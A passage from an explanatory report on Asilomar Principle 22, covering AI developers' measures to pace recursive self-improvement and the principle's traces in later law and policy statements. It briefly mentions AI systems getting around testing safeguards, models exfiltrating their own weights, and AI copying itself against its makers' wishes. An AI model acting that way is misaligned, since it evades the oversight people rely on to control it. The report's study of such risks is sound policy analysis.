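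If a new model takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds at most 8%, and probably less, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. The wait matters more as the self-improvement loop gets faster. If every generation had to wait for the one before, a 14-day minimum would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day minimum six, and a 90-day minimum four. This prevents an endless series of ever-shorter rounds in a finite time, but it does not limit how large each improvement can be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the thinking behind the whole approach. He agrees that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but considers even the best of Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

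Limits on ability would address the size of the improvements. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would measure ability by perplexity, which shows how well a pre-trained model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the "loss", and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. In natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

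Perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power because it would reflect many of the gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on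 Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Loss figures from different companies also can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own private code. A shared test set held by an outside party would fix that, but not the problem with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's essays don't name an outside verifier. Kaplan's objections are a good case against using loss alone, but a weaker one against using it together with a test of the finished model.

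Stopping is the strongest measure and the easiest to recognise. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer pause certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, that others pause related work too, and that they resume only once safeguards are good enough. Joint pauses reduce the fear that a careful company will fall behind a careless one, but they require rivals to trust each other's tests, and competition law may restrict them. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't check that promise, because it depends on the company's future opinion.

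### What the developers commit to

The three leading Western developers each have a safety framework that covers automated AI research. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so readers should check for newer versions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
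|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | Progress at twice the fastest rate before AI contributed much, observed or expected, with AI a plausible cause | "High": every researcher gains the equivalent of a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI substantially speeds up progress, or can replace any Google team that works on improving AI at a similar cost |
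| What follows? | Analysis in regular risk reports, with outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a written safety case before large-scale use inside the company |
| Who decides? | The company; its trust approves the outside reviewers | The chief executive or a delegate, on internal advice; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
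| Can the developer change the rule? | Yes | Yes, including when a rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards | Yes |

OpenAI's framework comes closest to the 1976 guidelines, because it requires a halt at a stated level of ability. But the company itself writes the safeguards that would end the halt. None of the three frameworks has an outsider decide whether the developer has crossed a threshold.

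Anthropic's threshold was first tested in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The statements are compatible because the first is about the company's direction and the second is about a single model. Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast was the cautious choice. The 14-day wait and the training delay came within three weeks, but Amodei presents them as voluntary, so the company could drop them without breaking its policy.

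GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of ability, and that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies on a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. The course notes *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* record that the revision removed the 2023 commitment to pause.

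According to MarketNews, Anthropic's reasons were that ability thresholds had proved blurrier than it expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a company could hardly meet the highest security requirements alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but thinks the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how its rivals respond. Both positions are reasonable, but an honest statement that a company might not stop is still not the strict measure that Principle 22 requires.

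Some of the later changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The roadmap also contains goals that the company could visibly miss. One was to build an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, though the company assessed this itself. A policy framework on the pace of development is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

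Other changes show how easily Anthropic can revise its own rule. The policy went from version 3.0 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in under five months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes, three months before the company declared that threshold met. The new threshold may well be better than the old one, but a laboratory in 1976 could not rewrite the definition of an airlock before an inspection. Amodei seems to accept the general point. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

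### A checklist for any developer

A developer's measures are strict only if it has a good answer to every question here. A bad answer to question 3, 6 or 7 is enough to show that they are not strict.

1. Did the developer fix the trigger before reaching it, and could an outsider recognise it?
2. Do the measures cover models that only the developer's own staff and agents use?
3. What must the developer do, or stop doing, once it reaches the trigger?
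4. Do named people understand how each new model is trained and tested, and can they refuse to go on?
5. Has anyone outside the company tested whether a thief, an insider or the model itself could get the weights out?
6. Can an outside inspector see the important evidence and publish a disagreement without the developer's consent?
7. Who can relax the rule once it starts to cost the developer money, and must they show evidence that the danger has fallen?
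8. Has the developer ever delayed or given up something valuable because of the rule?

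## How to trace the principle's influence on law and policy

By late 2026, heads of government, members of Congress and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for controls on advanced AI, and several of them named AI that builds better AI as the danger. Principle 22 had raised the same concern nine years earlier, but that does not make it the source of theirs. The evidence for influence comes in three grades:

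1. **Citation.** The authors of a later text adopt the Asilomar principles or cite them by name.
2. **Close wording.** The later text is so similar in its phrasing that its authors probably worked from Principle 22, or from something based on it.
3. **Shared idea.** The authors express a similar concern in their own words.

If a law or policy shares an idea with the principle, that does not show that the principle influenced it, because its drafters could easily have found the idea elsewhere. I. J. Good had published it by 1965, and anyone who followed the news in 2026 could see AI helping to build AI.

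One way to test a resemblance to Principle 22 is to ask how likely it would be if the drafters had never heard of Asilomar. As an invented example, suppose a reader initially puts the probability of influence at 50%. If a distinctive phrase would appear in half of the texts that Principle 22 influenced and in one in twenty of the others, finding it raises that probability to 91%. If a general worry about self-improving AI would appear in 90% of the influenced texts and 80% of the others, finding it raises the probability only to 53%.

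### Texts that cite the principles

California's legislature has considered the principles twice. The Assembly passed resolution ACR 215 on 25 June 2018, and the Senate passed it on 30 August (California Legislature, *ACR 215*, 2018). It had 73 sponsors and no votes against it in either house. The secretary of state filed it on 7 September as Resolution Chapter 206 (California Legislature, *CA ACR215*, 2018).

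The second attempt, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), failed. It reprints all 23 principles, including the full text of Principle 22. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none in August 2023, but the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee nine days later and took no further action. The resolution lapsed on 30 November 2024, the last day of the two-year session, but AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives that as the enactment date in its entry *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023).

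Even the successful resolution did not change developers' legal obligations. A concurrent resolution states the opinion of both houses, does not go to the governor, and creates no duties or penalties. ACR 96 would have ordered only that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to its author. The Future of Life Institute called the 2018 resolution "legislation", but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". California's legislature therefore endorsed Principle 22 without making its strict measures a legal requirement.

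The legislators endorsed the principles as a package, as the signatories had, and they too showed little interest in Principle 22 itself. In *ACR 96* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed job losses, surveillance, facial recognition and social media, but mentioned self-improvement only when reprinting the list of principles. Its analysis states that the resolution does not specifically address the existential threat from AI, although Principle 21 refers to "catastrophic or existential risks".

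Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, presented the principles to Vermont legislators in testimony in 2021. The testimony is evidence that legislators heard about the principles, but it doesn't show that they acted on them. The Vermont General Assembly's *Act No. 132 (H.410)* created a division to review the AI that the state government develops, uses or buys, which has little to do with self-improving systems.

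The Future of Life Institute's best-known use of the principles is its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which quotes Principle 20, not Principle 22. The letter cites the "widely-endorsed" principles for the view that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", a condition that Principle 22 lacks. Principle 20 suited their purpose better because they objected to the race to build ever more powerful models, whether or not those models could improve themselves.

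Two months later, a California legislator turned much of the letter into a draft resolution, AJR 6. The draft (California Legislature, 2023) repeats the letter's quotation from Principle 20 but calls for the US government to impose the moratorium. It did not get past its first committee. A reader can trace the quotation from Asilomar to the open letter to the draft resolution. This is better evidence of influence than any available for Principle 22 on its own.

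### Texts with similar wording

In October 2023 the G7 published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists risks that developers should consider in testing, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Recital 110 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act uses the same phrase and attributes its list of risks to "international approaches". A recital explains a law and imposes no duty by itself. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the recital helps show what those risks include.

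These passages resemble Principle 22, but they have a much closer source in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a set of voluntary commitments from July 2023. In it, companies agreed to consider the capacity of models to "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The American and G7 lists also follow nearly the same order, from weapons and cyberattacks through the use of tools to self-replication and harm to society. Both qualify the item on cyberattacks with the words "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have written that clause independently, so the G7 drafters almost certainly worked from the American text. They added "training other models", which the EU's drafters kept.

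The White House text does not show where the term "self-replicate" came from. The term is much older than Principle 22, and before GPT-4's release in March 2023, evaluators had tested whether it could self-replicate. Those tests are at least as likely a source as Asilomar.

The other candidate comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), drawn up in Beijing, begins with a red line headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", under which no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...".

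| Principle 22 | White House, 2023 | Hiroshima Process, 2023, and EU recital, 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "designed to" | "capacity", so ability is enough | Any risk from such models, whatever their purpose | "be able to", so ability is enough |
| "recursively self-improve" | No equivalent | "training other models", which need not be better | "improve itself", or create systems "of similar or greater abilities" |
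| "self-replicate" | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" | "copy … itself", including exact copies |
| "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity" | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| "must be subject to" | A voluntary promise | Voluntary in the G7 code; an aid to reading binding duties in the EU | "No AI system should" |
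| "strict safety and control measures" | Attention during testing | Attention during testing, and steps to reduce the risk | A ban unless people approve and help |

None of the later texts includes the condition about rapid growth, the most distinctive part of Principle 22. The White House, G7 and EU texts share little with it beyond one technical word, so they belong with the shared ideas. The Beijing statement is a stronger candidate for influence because it pairs copying with improvement, as Principle 22 does. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also links the two, since he signed the Asilomar principles and attended the Beijing meeting. But he and the other scientists had many other sources for the same concern, so the principle's influence on the statement is plausible but unproven.

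An explicit citation is better evidence of influence than similar wording. In IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the scientists ask developers to show their governments that their systems stay within agreed red lines, and give "those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement" as the example.

The differences in wording affect which systems each text covers. A model that can copy itself against its makers' wishes would cross the Beijing line, but Principle 22, read literally, would not cover it. A fast self-improvement loop in which staff approve and assist with every step could fall under Principle 22 without crossing the Beijing line.

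The Beijing scientists also proposed ways to enforce their red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and countries would have to meet common standards to access global markets. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines took the general idea to the United Nations (UN), asking governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. A year later, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no such agreement existed.

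### Texts that share only the idea

The 2026 appeals differ in what they ask for, and only some of them ask anyone to slow down.

In Pacing the Frontier (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) warned the US government that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* dates the statement to 29 July.

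This request was only for the means to slow down later, which may explain why the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed it, along with Amodei and several other Anthropic founders. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports that he planned, in the following days, to urge companies to reduce the risks. He also wanted red lines, and independent verification instead of companies' own reports. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (Katanich, 2026) quotes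 his complaint that most people accepted that AI needs governing, "but where is the action?"

Türk's request soon became more specific. According to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he urged an immediate limit on the use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. This is very close to Principle 22 in substance, since it makes self-improvement conditional on safety. But Türk can only recommend such a limit.

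On 21 September a group of national leaders published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission among its backers. They want mandatory testing of frontier models. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the appeal also covers shared reporting of incidents and a possible UN-backed institution. The appeal is not binding, but it has more potential force than an open letter because these leaders could write mandatory testing into their own countries' laws.

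A statement followed three days later, organised by AI Safety Connect (a group that brings diplomats and AI safety researchers together) and others. The statement's themes were pacing, coordination and building governments' capacity to deal with AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed such calls but argued that the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

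The only proposal here that would create enforceable duties is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. According to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover nearly the same subject as Principle 22, but would prohibit what the principle allows under strict safety and control measures.

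### The institute's own change of position

The Future of Life Institute has moved in the same direction as Casar. In 2017 it published a principle that allowed developers to build self-improving systems under strict safeguards. On 28 September 2026 its policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the national leaders by asking countries to press companies for an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement. He also wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future US-China agreement, and opposed any law shielding AI companies from liability.

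By November the Future of Life Institute wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI) altogether. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a joint statement against the company. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Aguirre called on Anthropic to "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies and accused it of warning the public about self-improvement while boasting to investors that self-improvement was a competitive advantage.

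The institute's evidence includes Anthropic's share filing, which discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and the company's withdrawal of its earlier promise to pause. The institute also accuses Anthropic of weakening proposed AI laws. Its case is serious but partly overstated. A share filing is public, so it is poor evidence of what a company does "in private", though the institute also cites a leaked investor presentation from 2023. The institute doesn't compare Anthropic with other developers in enough detail to show that Anthropic is the worst. Some of the best evidence is available only because Anthropic published it or let METR inspect the company.

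Aguirre warns about AI that improves itself or builds its successors autonomously, whereas people at Anthropic still choose most of the goals. The charge therefore depends on counting self-improvement loops that include people, or on what the company plans to do next.

Anthropic acknowledges the danger. Amodei told the UN in September that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The institute quotes his view that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", though he favours a legal speed limit rather than a halt.

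Neither of the institute's statements invokes Principle 22, although Brakel could have. The principle implies that if no existing safeguards are strict enough, developers should wait for better ones, which is roughly what he asked for. Aguirre's demand is harder to derive from the principle, which sets conditions for building self-improving systems but does not require anyone to give up the attempt. Amodei's "very carefully, if at all" is closer to the principle's 2017 wording. He and the institute now disagree about whether a developer can make its safeguards strict enough while it keeps building.
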